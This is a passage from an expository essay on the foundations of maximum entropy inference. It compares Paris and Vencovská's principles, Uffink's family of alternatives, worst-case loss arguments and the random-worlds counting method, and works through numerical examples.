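Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, compares maximum entropy with centre of mass on four principles: relativisation, obstinacy, independence and irrelevant information. Maximum entropy satisfies all four, while centre of mass satisfies only relativisation. Centre of mass fails even language invariance, the special case of irrelevant information in which the reasoner gains new vocabulary but no new knowledge. In Jaeger's example, a reasoner knows only a range for the probability that a coin lands heads. Adding the proposition that the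 coin is a quarter to the vocabulary changes the probability that centre of mass gives to heads, although nothing links the two. Jaeger, who defends centre of mass on other points, finds this quite disturbing.

Other processes come closer to satisfying all the principles. *A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* names several that satisfy many of them, including minimum distance, which picks the permitted probability function with the smallest sum of squared probabilities, and limit centre of mass, which applies centre of mass to larger and larger vocabularies.

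Suppose two machines each work with probability 0.7, and we know nothing else. The probability that both work can be anything from 0.4 to 0.7. Maximum entropy gives 0.49, the product of the two probabilities, and is the only one of the four methods compared here that agrees with the independence principle. Minimum distance gives 0.45, limit centre of mass about 0.51, and centre of mass 0.55.

Minimum distance also violates the principle of irrelevant information, because learning that a third, unconnected machine works with probability 0.9 raises the method's answer for the first two from 0.45 to 0.475. It violates open-mindedness as well. If two machines each work with probability 0.8, it gives probability 0 to both being broken, although the knowledge base allows a probability as high as 0.2.

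Adamčík and Wilmers, in *The Irrelevant Information Principle for Collective Probabilistic Reasoning*, describe the principle of irrelevant information as plausible but very hard to satisfy. It is crucial to the 1990 theorem, and almost all the commonly used alternatives to maximum entropy fail it. Few people would want to give it up, because the probability that a valve is safe should not change when somebody mentions the failure rate of an unrelated circuit.

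### Whether consistency alone leads to entropy

Jos Uffink attacked the claim that only maximum entropy is consistent. *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?* (1995) reviews the existing arguments and concludes that the uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions. Uffink also exhibited a whole family of rules that meet the reasonable part of the requirements. Each maximises

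(p₁^q + p₂^q + …)^(1/(1−q))

for some positive number q. As q approaches 1, the rule becomes maximum entropy. With q = 2 it is minimum distance, the process that gave 0.45 for the two machines.

Jizba and Korbel work out what each of Shore and Johnson's axioms implies. Uniqueness, permutation and subset independence together require the function being maximised to be a sum with one term per state, or equivalent to such a sum. System independence makes each term a power, p^q. Requiring a uniform default makes q positive, but the five axioms do not set it to 1.

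Shore and Johnson reached q = 1 by also assuming that the joint distribution of two systems, each with its own constraints, is the product of the two separate distributions. That is fair if the reasoner knows that the systems are independent. In that case, maximising any member of Uffink's family gives the same result jointly as separately, because the sum of the q-th powers for the pair equals the product of the two separate sums. But the constraints in the proof only leave out any interaction, and Jizba and Korbel object that having no information about an interaction differs from knowing that there is none.

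Uffink's reading of the axioms has gained ground in the specialist literature. *When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson*, a 2019 paper on how the two sets of axioms relate, calls the missing requirement strong system independence, which means that a reasoner may treat disjoint subsystems as independent. The paper confirms that the usual entropy is the only choice once this requirement is added. Some physicists, among them Steve Pressé, have argued that other members of the family introduce biases that the data do not warrant. *Foundations of entropy in complex systems*, a 2026 review, reports their argument but also reports that the original axioms admit the whole family. *q-Exponential Random Graphs* (2026) makes the same criticism of the 1980 proof. It builds network models from other members of the family because models based on the usual entropy make links independent when the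 constraints are simple.

The critics are right about what Shore and Johnson proved. Their argument does not carry over to Paris and Vencovská's theorem, which has no such hidden step. It lists independence openly as a principle, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject that principle. But rejecting independence would not be enough to make minimum distance acceptable, because minimum distance also violates the irrelevant information principle, as do almost all the other commonly used processes. Uffink's work does show that the principles require more than consistency, since a reasoner who follows a rule with q = 2 does not contradict themselves.

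### Ignorance of a link and belief in independence

The independence principle therefore needs its own defence. Critics of the 1990 theorem complained that not knowing of any dependence is different from believing in independence. Paris and Vencovská argued against this complaint and several others in *In Defence of the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* (1997).

In the two-machine example, the product, 0.49, is the only probability for both machines working that leaves the probability of one unchanged when we learn whether the other works. Symmetry does not determine this answer, since 0.49 is not the midpoint of the permitted range. Any other answer assumes a link between the machines. Someone who follows centre of mass gives 0.55 to both working, and on learning that the first machine works must raise the probability for the second from 0.70 to 0.79. Someone who follows minimum distance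 must lower it to 0.64. Neither has any information that would justify a change in either direction.

This defence works for degrees of belief, but much less well if the numbers are supposed to describe a physical system. Machines in the same building, for example, often fail together. A reasoner who knows this should include it in the knowledge base, but a scientist estimating an unknown distribution may have no figure to put there.

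Jizba and Korbel also give a quantum example in which the usual entropy produces too much correlation instead of too little. Two particles are entangled when their states are correlated in a way that separate descriptions of the two cannot reproduce. Suppose an experiment has measured only the average value b of a certain joint quantity. When b is between about 0.41 and 0.5, the maximum-entropy state is entangled, although an unentangled state fits the measurement equally well. The problem disappears when q is 2 or more. Anyone who used the maximum-entropy state to plan a quantum communication scheme might rely on entanglement that does not exist. This is a good reason for caution in physics but a weaker objection to Paris, whose numbers are not meant to estimate anything.

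The 1997 paper also answered the charge that the theorem's knowledge bases are unnatural. Paris later conceded that linear constraints on a finite language look like a very special setting, but observed that discussions in formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, often involve it. Many expert statements also take this form, including most rules that contain a percentage. However, the setting cannot express statements about every individual or about relations between individuals.

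### Using how the information arose

Jaeger objects to the idea behind all these principles, that we should assume as little as possible beyond what the knowledge base contains. Jaeger thinks it is at least as reasonable to prefer the probability function most likely to have produced the information we received.

Suppose a report on a two-party election states that one party won at least 5% of the votes and the other at least 55%. Maximum entropy gives a 45% probability that a random voter chose the smaller party, since that is the most even split the figures allow. Jaeger finds it far more sensible to suppose that the figures are a partial count with 60% of the votes in, which extrapolates to about 8% for the smaller party. Similarly, someone who hears that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9 might guess that an experimenter observed 75% heads and added a margin on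 each side, whereas maximum entropy gives 0.6.

Jaeger suggests, as a first formal condition for this way of thinking, that the chosen function should never lie on the edge of the permitted set. This conflicts with obstinacy, because we can always add a constraint that the chosen function only just satisfies, which puts it on the edge of the new permitted set. Obstinacy then requires the reasoner to keep that function, while Jaeger's condition requires a different one.

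The examples are persuasive mostly because they draw on knowledge about elections and coin experiments that is not among the constraints. Jaeger admits that they break the Watts Assumption, but replies that the general principle could apply even without such background. Jaeger leaves open how to state the principle as exact conditions and whether any process would satisfy them, so it does not yet provide a result to compare with the 1990 theorem. Paris makes a related concession about the coin. If someone told him that it had landed heads 750 times in 1,000 tosses, he could be persuaded to abandon 1/2, but he would then know considerably more than that heads is at least as likely as tails.

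### Whether the principles were chosen to fit

Some critics accused Paris and Vencovská of fabricating the principles to arrive at maximum entropy. Paris denies it, and earlier and independent work gives him some support. Shore and Johnson had already worked with similar requirements, and Csiszár reached a uniqueness result independently. The pair's motives have little bearing on whether the principles are true. Given the uniqueness theorem, anyone who accepts the principles has to accept the answers, so anyone who finds an answer absurd, such as the 0.452 for "bird", has to name a principle they reject or a fact they left out.

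*A Foundational Approach to Generalising the Maximum Entropy Inference Process* grants that individual principles may be open to philosophical challenge, but calls maximum entropy something like a gold standard because no other known inference process satisfies an equally convincing set of principles. That seems about right. It is weaker than claiming that maximum entropy is inevitable, and a better list of principles could overturn it. Landes presents the theorem sympathetically but claims that maximum entropy fails if the aim is to reconstruct rational human thinking.

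*Common Sense and Maximum Entropy* (Paris, 1998) later argues that, within this narrow setting, a single principle is enough to characterise the method, namely that essentially similar problems should have essentially similar solutions. Paris shares this idea with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Several of the earlier principles are clearly instances of it, since relabelling a problem's atoms or adding unrelated facts leaves the problem essentially the same.

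The shorter version is harder to accuse of hand-picking, since hardly anyone would deny the slogan, but the whole dispute is now about what "essentially" means. Atomicity, a principle that Paris himself formulated, shows how problematic that word can be. It requires that answers stay the same when we replace a basic proposition throughout with a compound statement in other terms, such as "A" with "A₁ or A₂". Many people would regard the two versions as the same problem.

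Halpern and Koller report Paris's proof that no inference process satisfies atomicity. A simple case shows why. Suppose we know nothing, and the process gives p some probability. Atomicity lets us replace p by its negation, so p and not-p must have the same probability, 1/2. It also lets us replace p by any of the four atoms formed from two other propositions. Each atom must then have probability 1/2, so the four probabilities would sum to 2 instead of 1.

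Critics had long objected that maximum entropy's answers change with the choice of basic terms, as in the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld's example of a die whose outcomes can be divided in two ways. After Paris's proof, that objection no longer favours any rival that also picks a single probability function for every knowledge base. In the 1997 paper, Paris and Vencovská went further, arguing that atomicity was never a reasonable demand. As Jaeger summarises their position, whether a reasoner's language has the one term "A" or the two terms "A₁" and "A₂" is itself relevant information, so the two problems are not essentially similar.

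## The argument from least information and worst-case loss

Maximum entropy had supporters long before Paris and Vencovská stated their principles, mostly because of a simpler argument that the physicist Edwin Jaynes made popular from 1957 onwards. Jaynes held that someone with partial knowledge should adopt the probability function that fits this knowledge and adds as little information as possible, because anything added is something the person does not know. Entropy measures how much uncertainty a function leaves, so of the functions that fit, the one with the greatest entropy adds the least information.

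### What "information" means here

Jaynes took entropy from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which learning that an event of probability x has happened gives −ln x units of information. Entropy is the average of this quantity over the atoms, which is how much a reasoner should expect to learn from finding out which atom is true.

Hunter (2013), in *Uncertain Reasoning using Maximum Entropy Inference*, considers the objection that the technical definition of information is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. The information theorist Richard Hamming had pointed out that, on the technical definition, the most informative book of a given length is one whose letters are chosen at random, though nobody would learn anything from it. If information is defined this way, it is hard to see why a reasoner should want to add as little of it as possible.

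Hunter replies that information is always about some particular set of possibilities. The random book gives the most information about which letters are on its own pages, because no reader could have predicted any of them. But people usually read to find out about something else, such as the weather. The information a book gives about the weather is our uncertainty about the weather before reading minus our uncertainty afterwards, which is zero for the random book. Hamming's example therefore involves the same kind of information about two different subjects.

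Hunter also argues that the logarithm matches the ordinary idea of information. When we learn two independent facts, the amounts of information should add, while the probabilities multiply. Apart from a choice of unit, only the logarithm turns products into sums, given some mild conditions such as continuity. Learning that one fair coin landed heads gives 0.69 units of information, and learning that two did gives 1.39.

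This seems a good answer to Hamming. It makes entropy a reasonable measure of what a reasoner still has to learn, but it doesn't show that the reasoner should maximize that amount. In the earlier example where we know only that p has probability at most 0.3, maximum entropy chooses 0.3, the top of the range, which doesn't look much like a refusal to commit.

### A game against an opponent

Doyle (1982), in *Why maximize entropy?*, traces the wish to assume little to the memory of being burned after jumping to conclusions, and turns it into a game. You know the constraints and announce a probability function q. An opponent then picks the true function t, which can be any function that satisfies the constraints. Somebody draws an atom at random with the probabilities in t, and you pay −ln of the probability you had given to that atom. If you gave it probability 1 you pay nothing, if you gave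 it 0.5 you pay 0.69, and if you gave it 0.01 you pay 4.61. Your expected loss is

L(t, q) = −(t₁ ln q₁ + t₂ ln q₂ + …)

The maximum-entropy function is the announcement with the smallest worst-case expected loss. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, credit this result to a 1979 paper by Flemming Topsøe and say that it had attracted little attention.

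The proof has two parts. Let m be the maximum-entropy function.

Suppose you announce some q other than m. For every positive x, ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only when x is 1. Substituting qᵢ/tᵢ for x, multiplying by tᵢ and summing over the atoms shows that L(t, q) is at least H(t), with equality only when q equals t. So if the opponent picks m as the truth, you expect to lose more than H(m).

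Now suppose you announce m, and the opponent picks any permitted t. Because the permitted set is convex, it also contains the mixture (1 − s)m + st for every s between 0 and 1. No mixture has more entropy than m, so the slope of the entropy at s = 0 cannot be positive. Differentiating gives that slope as

−Σ (tᵢ − mᵢ)(ln mᵢ + 1) = L(t, m) − H(m)

where the 1 drops out because t and m both sum to 1. Hence L(t, m) is at most H(m), whatever the opponent does. (Any atom to which m gives probability 0 has probability 0 in every permitted function, so it plays no part.)

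Announcing m therefore guarantees an expected loss of at most H(m). No other announcement, even one that breaks the constraints, guarantees this.

When all the constraints are linear equations, the expected loss equals H(m) for every permitted truth. For example, if the knowledge base contains only P(p and q) = 1/3, m gives each of the other three atoms 2/9. The loss is 1.10 if "p and q" is true and 1.50 otherwise. The opponent can move probability among the other three atoms but cannot change their total of 2/3, so the expected loss is always 1.37.

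The proof fails when the set of allowed distributions is not convex. Grünwald (2013), in *Maximum Entropy and the Glasses You are Looking Through*, considers a reasoner who knows that p has probability either 0.1 or 0.95. Maximum entropy gives 0.1, and the expected loss is 2.19 if the truth is 0.95. Announcing 0.5 gives an expected loss of 0.69 in either case, which is the smallest possible worst-case loss. Grünwald finds 0.5 more reasonable. Someone persuaded by the loss argument should therefore depart from maximum entropy for knowledge bases of this kind.

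### The worst case and the average

If we know only that p has probability at most 0.3, the game has two outcomes, p and not-p. Compare announcing 0.3 with announcing 0.15, which is the answer from a Bayesian prior that treats all values from 0 to 0.3 as equally likely:

| Announced probability of p | Expected loss if the truth is 0 | Expected loss if the truth is 0.3 | Average loss if the truth is spread evenly from 0 to 0.3 |
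|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.484 |
| 0.15 | 0.163 | 0.683 | 0.423 |

For both announcements, the expected loss rises steadily with the true probability, so the worst case is a true probability of 0.3. In that case, the expected loss is 0.072 lower for announcing 0.3 than for announcing 0.15. On average, it is 0.061 lower for announcing 0.15. The two are equally good when the true probability is about 0.22, and below that 0.15 is better.

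Both answers are correct, but they solve different problems. An answer of 0.3 minimizes the worst-case loss, while 0.15 minimizes the average loss if the possible truths are treated as equally likely.

### Why the loss is logarithmic

Doyle asked whether the game was designed just to produce the maximum-entropy function, since any point is the maximum of some function. The answer depends on whether the logarithm can be justified independently.

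Grünwald defends logarithmic loss by considering repeated betting. Suppose that tickets on p and on not-p each cost 1 unit and that a winning ticket pays 2. A gambler stakes all their capital in every round, always putting the same fraction on p, and reinvests whatever comes back. Over many independent rounds, the logarithm of the capital grows by ln 2 minus the expected logarithmic loss per round. If p has probability 0.3, a gambler who stakes 0.3 on it gains about 8.6% a round in the long run, while one who stakes 0.15 gains about 1%. If p has probability 0.15, the first gambler gains 23% and the second 31%. Betting according to the maximum-entropy function therefore gives the highest long-run growth that a gambler can guarantee under the constraints. But as Grünwald notes, a gambler who plays once and wants the largest expected winnings should put everything on the likelier outcome, so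 this defence applies only to people who reinvest.

Logarithmic loss also corresponds to message length, because an efficient code gives an outcome of probability x a codeword of about −log₂ x bits. Many decisions resemble neither coding nor reinvestment, and other losses lead to other answers. Grünwald and Dawid show that each loss has its own entropy, which is the smallest expected loss that someone who knows the true probability function can achieve. Maximising that entropy protects against the worst case in the same way.

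They work through a quantity that can be −1, 0 or 1 and whose average is known. For an average of 0.5, their formulas give:

| Loss | Probability of −1 | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 |
| Brier score | 0.083 | 0.333 | 0.583 |
| Pay 1 for naming the wrong outcome | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the announced probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the rest. Its entropy is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so maximising that entropy gives the minimum-distance process, which gave a 0.45 chance that both machines work. Anyone who measures loss by the Brier score therefore has as good a worst-case argument for minimum distance as Jaynes's followers have for maximum entropy.

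The usual reason for preferring logarithmic loss to the Brier score is that your loss should depend only on the probability you gave to the actual outcome. If you gave that outcome 0.5, your Brier score is 0.5 when you put the rest on a single alternative and 0.375 when you split it evenly between two. With three or more outcomes, only logarithmic loss meets this condition and also makes it uniquely best to announce the true probability function when you know it. The condition is a reasonable demand on a measure of accuracy, but a doctor who knows how much harm each error would do has no reason to replace those harms with a logarithm.

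### Landes and Williamson's version for degrees of belief

In *Objective Bayesianism and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Landes and Williamson (2013) wanted to derive all three norms of objective Bayesianism from worst-case loss. These norms say that degrees of belief should be probabilities, should fit the evidence about physical chances, and should otherwise be as even as possible. Philosophers usually defend each norm with a separate argument. People whose degrees of belief are not probabilities may accept a set of bets that is certain to lose, people whose beliefs differ from known chances lose in the long run, and evenness protects against the worst expected loss.

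They begin with a reasoner who gives each proposition some non-negative number, and they don't assume that the numbers add up as probabilities do. The reasoner has no idea what an error will cost, so Landes and Williamson propose four presumptions about the loss when a proposition turns out to be true:

- Full belief in it costs nothing.
- The loss increases as belief in it decreases.
- The loss depends only on the belief in that proposition.
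- If the reasoner's beliefs treat two subject matters as independent, the loss on a truth from each is the sum of the separate losses.

They prove that only −ln of the degree of belief, or a positive multiple of it, satisfies all four.

Scoring only the atoms isn't enough, because a reasoner whose beliefs need not be probabilities could give sensible numbers to the atoms and an absurd one to "p or q". Landes and Williamson instead score every partition, meaning a set of propositions of which exactly one is true, and give each partition a weight. They require every proposition to belong to at least one partition with positive weight. The beliefs with the smallest worst-case total loss are then probabilities that fit the evidence (or lie on the edge of what it permits) and maximise an entropy with the same weights.

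This weighted entropy differs from the usual entropy, which counts only the partition into atoms. Suppose the probability of "p and q" plus twice the probability of "p and not-q" is 0.1. Maximizing the usual entropy gives "p and q" a probability of 0.075. Weighting all partitions equally gives 0.086, and weighting only the partitions into two propositions gives 0.095. The difference disappears when there is only one basic proposition, so the answer to the running example is still 0.3.

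Landes and Williamson recover the usual entropy in two steps. First, they show that as the weights on all the other partitions shrink towards zero, the answers approach the maximum-entropy answer, which they accept as a limit of acceptable answers. Second, they appeal to language invariance. Under equal weights, adding an unrelated proposition to the language can change an atom's probability from 0.533 to 0.530, whereas the maximum-entropy probability never changes in this way. They conjecture that no other suitable weighting is language invariant. They call the result a qualified justification because it permits any sufficiently even function and only makes the maximum-entropy one a natural choice. The second step relies on a common-sense principle of the kind Paris and Vencovská used, so the loss argument is not a fully independent argument for maximum entropy.

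Their editorial *Maximum Entropy Applied to Inductive Logic and Reasoning* (2015) summarises the argument as one about avoiding avoidable losses, and reports that they have extended it to languages that can describe individuals and their properties.

### Why prepare for the worst

Nothing chooses the true probabilities in order to maximize a reasoner's loss, and anyone with an opinion about which truths are likelier has a reason to weight them accordingly. Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether people should guard against the worst case, and they warn that worst-case rules have problems. Landes remarks that arguments from utility look much more objective than arguments from common-sense principles, but that somebody still has to explain where the utility function and the decision rule come from.

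Even a cautious reasoner might not choose maximum entropy. In the running example, a true probability of 0.3 is the worst case partly because p is then hard for anyone to predict, and even a person who knew that probability would expect to lose 0.611. Regret is the extra expected loss from not knowing the true probability. Grünwald and Dawid think that in many statistical problems it is more natural to minimize the worst regret than the worst loss. In the example, announcing about 0.115 does this, with a regret of 0.123 whether the true probability is 0 or 0.3. The worst regret is 0.163 for announcing 0.15 and 0.357 for announcing 0.3, the maximum-entropy answer.

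Grünwald advises treating the maximum-entropy function as a strategy for the game instead of a guess at the truth. Even when the function is wrong about the world, a reasoner who adopts it will correctly calculate their own expected logarithmic loss if the constraints are linear equations, because that loss is the same under every distribution the constraints allow. In the example with P(p and q) = 1/3, they will correctly expect to lose 1.37, although the true probability of p could be anything from 1/3 to 1. Their answers to other questions may be wrong, and Grünwald uses this distinction to answer part of the objection about redescribing a problem.

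The game also assumes that there is a true probability function for the opponent to pick. That makes sense when the constraints describe chances or frequencies. It fits less well with Paris's view that the numbers are degrees of belief and not estimates of anything, because a reasoner whose constraints describe only their own beliefs has no set of possible true functions to guard against. Grünwald expects Bayesians to object to a unique true distribution, but says that a form of the analysis works without one.

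## Counting possible worlds and when the count agrees with maximum entropy

The random-worlds method of Bacchus and colleagues counts possible worlds, and for a large class of knowledge bases it gives the same answers as maximum entropy. Unlike the worst-case argument, it does not require a loss function or a reason to prepare for the worst.

### The method and the running example

The degree of belief in a statement is the fraction of the equally likely worlds fitting the knowledge base in which the statement is true. When the number of individuals, N, is unknown, the degree of belief is the limit of that fraction as N grows. A world specifies everyone's properties and which individual each name refers to. In *Generating New Beliefs From Old* (2013), a reasoner starts with a uniform distribution over worlds and conditions it on the knowledge base. Random worlds is therefore a kind of Bayesian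 conditioning in which every reasoner has the same prior.

Suppose a group has ten members, at most 30% of them have property p, and we want to know how likely it is that one member, Carol, has p.

| Members with p | Worlds | Worlds in which Carol has p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 45 | 9 |
| 3 | 120 | 36 |
| Total | 176 | 46 |

The middle column counts the ways to choose the members with p. In the last column Carol is one of them, and we choose the others from the remaining nine. The answer is 46/176, or 0.261. (A world also specifies which member is called Carol, but this multiplies both totals by ten.)

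With 100 members the answer is about 0.293, and with 1,000 it is about 0.299. In a large group, each drop of one member below the 30% limit leaves about 3/7 as many worlds as before. The average number of members with p is therefore about 0.75 below the limit, however large the group is. For a group of N members the answer is roughly 0.3 − 0.75/N, which approaches the maximum-entropy answer of 0.3 as N grows.

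Grove and colleagues advise anyone who knows N to use the count for that N. So for a ward of ten patients, the right figure under this method is 0.261, and 0.3 is an approximation.

### Why the percentages have to be approximate

A statement such as "80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis" usually summarises a lot of data. If it were exact, the number of jaundiced patients would have to be a multiple of five. No world with 101 members satisfies "exactly 30% have p". For most population sizes N, there would be no worlds to count, and so no limit as N grows.

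Bacchus and colleagues therefore take each percentage to hold within a small tolerance τ. Different statements can have different tolerances, because some measurements are more accurate than others. They let N grow while the tolerances stay fixed, and only then let the tolerances shrink to zero.

The order of these limits matters. With 101 members and a tolerance of 0.01, "approximately 30% have p" allows worlds in which 30 or 31 members have it. If we reduce the tolerance to 0.001 without adding members, no world qualifies, just as if the statement were exact. If N grows before the tolerance shrinks, some worlds qualify once N is large enough. Most of them have about as many members with p as the tolerance allows, because there are more worlds when the split is closer to even. The fraction with p therefore tends to 0.3 + τ as N grows, and then to 0.3 as the tolerance τ shrinks.

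Tolerances also complicate clearing denominators, which is harmless for exact percentages. "Almost no penguins fly" should limit the number of flying penguins relative to the number of penguins. Suppose the tolerance is 1% and penguins make up 0.5% of animals. If we clear the denominator without scaling the tolerance, the statement only limits flying penguins to 1% of all animals, which would be true even if every penguin flew. Grove and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the tolerance by penguins' share of animals too.

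The method does not always assign a degree of belief. If the fraction keeps oscillating as N grows, Bacchus and colleagues assign one only if its upper and lower limits converge to the same value as the tolerances shrink. They also exclude knowledge bases that cannot hold in large populations, such as "there are exactly seven individuals".

### From a statistic to a named individual

Direct inference is the step from "80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis" to a 0.8 degree of belief that Eric, a jaundiced patient, has hepatitis. Reichenbach treated this as a rule, but in the random-worlds method it is a theorem with a short proof.

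We can sort the worlds that fit the knowledge base into clusters, putting two worlds in the same cluster if they differ only in which individual is Eric. Every world in a cluster has the same jaundiced patients and the same hepatitis patients. If the knowledge base's only information about Eric is that he has jaundice, each jaundiced patient is Eric in exactly one world of the cluster. About 80% of those patients have hepatitis, so Eric has it in about 80% of the worlds in each cluster, and therefore in about 80% of all the worlds.

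The proof does not use entropy or require a large population, and it also works for statements about relations between individuals. Other statistics about hepatitis make no difference. Bacchus and colleagues add the assumptions that at most 5% of all patients have hepatitis and that almost all jaundiced patients with a fever have it. If we know only that Eric has jaundice, the probability that he has hepatitis remains 0.8.

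### Why worlds of high entropy dominate

Direct inference requires knowing what share of a class has some property. The running example gave only an upper limit on that share, and the answer was 0.3 because the share is close to the limit in most worlds. To generalise this, we need to count the worlds for each set of shares.

Let uᵢ be the share of individuals that satisfy atom i, so that Nᵢ = uᵢN individuals do. The number of ways to distribute N individuals among the atoms in these numbers is

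N! / (N₁! · N₂! · …)

Stirling's formula approximates ln m! by m ln m − m. If we apply it to every factorial, the terms without logarithms cancel, because the Nᵢ sum to N. The logarithm of the number of worlds is then approximately

N ln N − Σ Nᵢ ln Nᵢ = −N Σ uᵢ ln uᵢ = N·H(u)

The number of worlds with shares u grows like e^(N·H(u)). The logarithm in the entropy comes from the factorials in this count, so we don't need to choose it as a measure of information or loss.

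Grove and colleagues prove that this estimate is off by at most a polynomial factor in N, which matters little beside an exponential. Choosing which individual bears a name multiplies the count by at most N for each name.

In a large group, even a modest difference in entropy makes a large difference in the number of worlds. A 30–70 split has entropy 0.611 and a 20–80 split has 0.500. In a group of 100, worlds in which 30 members have p outnumber those in which 20 do by about 55,000 to 1. In a group of 1,000, worlds with 300 such members outnumber those with 200 by nearly 10⁴⁸ to 1.

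### From the count to the maximum-entropy answer

Suppose the knowledge base consists of linear constraints on the shares, each with a fixed tolerance, and let v be the permitted set of shares with the greatest entropy. Every permitted set of shares more than a small distance ε from v has entropy at least a fixed amount δ below H(v).

Each share is a multiple of 1/N, so with K atoms there are at most (N + 1)^K possible sets of shares. There are therefore at most a power of N times e^(N(H(v) − δ)) worlds far from v. Some worlds near v have entropy within δ/2 of the maximum, so there are at least e^(N(H(v) − δ/2)) divided by a power of N worlds near v. The ratio of far worlds to near worlds is at most a power of N times e^(−Nδ/2), which tends to zero. The difficult step is proving that suitable worlds near v exist for every large N, and Grove and colleagues needed techniques from algebraic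 geometry to do it.

In the limit, then, the reasoner is certain that the shares are within ε of v. Call this statement θ. For any query φ, the probability of φ is

P(φ | θ)·P(θ) + P(φ | not θ)·P(not θ)

where every probability is conditional on the knowledge base. The second term vanishes, so we can add θ to the knowledge base without changing any answer. But θ is a statistic, and direct inference applies to it. If we know only that an individual satisfies ψ, our degree of belief that it satisfies φ must be close to v's probability for "φ and ψ" divided by its probability for ψ. As ε and then the tolerances shrink to zero, this becomes the maximum-entropy answer.

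The theorem covers knowledge bases that give conditional probabilities, as exact values or intervals, for statements about simple properties of individuals. For a query about one individual, the limit of the count equals the maximum-entropy answer, provided the maximum-entropy function assigns positive probability to what we know about that individual.

Bacchus and colleagues give an example in which 10% of animals are birds, 20% of birds are black, and Clyde is an animal of unknown kind. The knowledge base doesn't mention the colour of animals that aren't birds, and in most worlds about half of them are black. The probability that Clyde is black is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. If maximum entropy always made properties independent, the probability would be 0.2, the rate for birds.

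Grove and colleagues' result also extends beyond linear constraints. For example, a knowledge base can include the constraint that being yellow and being a bird are approximately independent, which the 1990 uniqueness theorem does not cover. The result still requires a single function of greatest entropy and some technical conditions. The agreement between counting and maximum entropy fails for some defaults, and Grove and colleagues conjecture that it fails in general for knowledge bases that mention relations, as a later section explains.

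### Who found the connection

Paris and Vencovská had already proved a version of the theorem in *On the applicability of maximum entropy to inexact reasoning* (1989), a year before their uniqueness theorem. Their constraints gave the share of one class that belongs to another, and could not name individuals or state that two properties are independent. Paris and Vencovská also saw that these shares had to be approximate.

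In *Default Reasoning in Semantic Networks*, Shastri (1989) obtained a result of nearly the same scope for semantic networks, which store knowledge as a hierarchy of classes and their properties. The result assumes a population of fixed size and has no notion of approximate equality. A forerunner, *Evidential Reasoning in Semantic Networks*, applied maximum entropy to hierarchies with exceptions and conflicting information.

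The core of the argument goes back to nineteenth-century physics, where James Clerk Maxwell and Josiah Willard Gibbs used this kind of reasoning with particles as the individuals and the possible states of a particle as the atoms. *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)* (2006), an online notebook last revised in 2025, holds that one has to go back to this origin to appreciate the method properly. Jaynes named the effect and wrote about it in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima* (1979). Physicists seldom ask about one particular particle, but the doctor's question is about Eric, so Grove and colleagues started from a logic with names for individuals.

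### Specific classes and irrelevant facts

A real patient's record contains more than one fact, and we rarely have statistics for people who match it exactly. Bacchus and colleagues consider a knowledge base in which 90% of penguins swim, as do 5% of birds, 1% of sparrows, 30% of animals and almost all fish. Opus is a black penguin with a large nose. The knowledge base has no figure for large-nosed black penguins, but the sensible probability that Opus swims is clearly 0.9, which is the value random worlds gives.

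The reason is a symmetry among penguins. Every class with a swimming statistic contains either all the penguins or none of them, so two penguins can exchange swimming abilities without violating anything in the knowledge base, provided it mentions swimming only in these statistics. Opus therefore swims in the same fraction of worlds as any other penguin, about 90%. This is why the figure for penguins overrides the figure for birds and why the nose makes no difference.

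A fact becomes relevant when a statistic involves it. If Eric is tall and has jaundice and a fever, the probability that he has hepatitis is still 0.8 as long as the only statistic is the one about jaundice. If we also know that almost all jaundiced patients with a fever have hepatitis, the probability becomes 1, and his height remains irrelevant.

Random worlds can also give sensible answers when no single class is the right one. Suppose 90% of birds chirp but only 20% of moody magpies do, and Tweety is a magpie. Theories that choose one reference class would give a probability of 0.9 that Tweety chirps, because we don't know whether Tweety is moody. Bacchus and colleagues reply that ignoring the class of moody magpies amounts to assuming that magpies are generally not moody. Random worlds gives less than 0.9, and solving for the factors gives 0.83. In a typical world, about 15% of magpies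 are moody, and 94% of the others chirp.

Classes can also conflict without either containing the other. The standard example is Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose 80% of each group are pacifists and Nixon is the only person in both. There are four times as many ways to choose the Quaker pacifists with Nixon among them as without, and likewise for the Republicans. So there are 16 worlds in which Nixon is a pacifist for every one in which he is not, and the degree of belief is 16/17, or 0.94. Dempster's rule, an established formula for combining independent evidence, gives the same figure. If only 20% of Republicans were pacifists, the evidence from the two groups would cancel out and the degree of belief would be 0.5.

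Random worlds is also language invariant for every N, because adding a property that the knowledge base does not mention multiplies both counts in the fraction by 2^N.

### What equal weights assume

The theorem justifies maximum entropy without using information, loss or a list of principles. Bacchus and colleagues suggest that some people will find this justification more convincing than the information-theoretic one. But it is no stronger than its assumption that all worlds are equally likely.

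They defend that assumption, as described earlier, by saying that the knowledge base contains everything the reasoner knows. They add that the number of worlds is finite for every N, which avoids the paradoxes that indifference produces on a continuum.

Even so, giving all worlds equal weight is a strong assumption. It is the same as supposing that a separate fair coin flip decides whether each individual has each property. A reasoner who knows nothing about a population of 1,000 birds would then be over 99% sure that between 45% and 55% of them fly. Bacchus and colleagues themselves ask why it should be more likely that half of all birds fly than that a third do. With 900 birds, the worlds in which 450 fly outnumber those in which 300 fly by about 10²² to 1, and few people who claimed to know nothing about birds would accept such odds.

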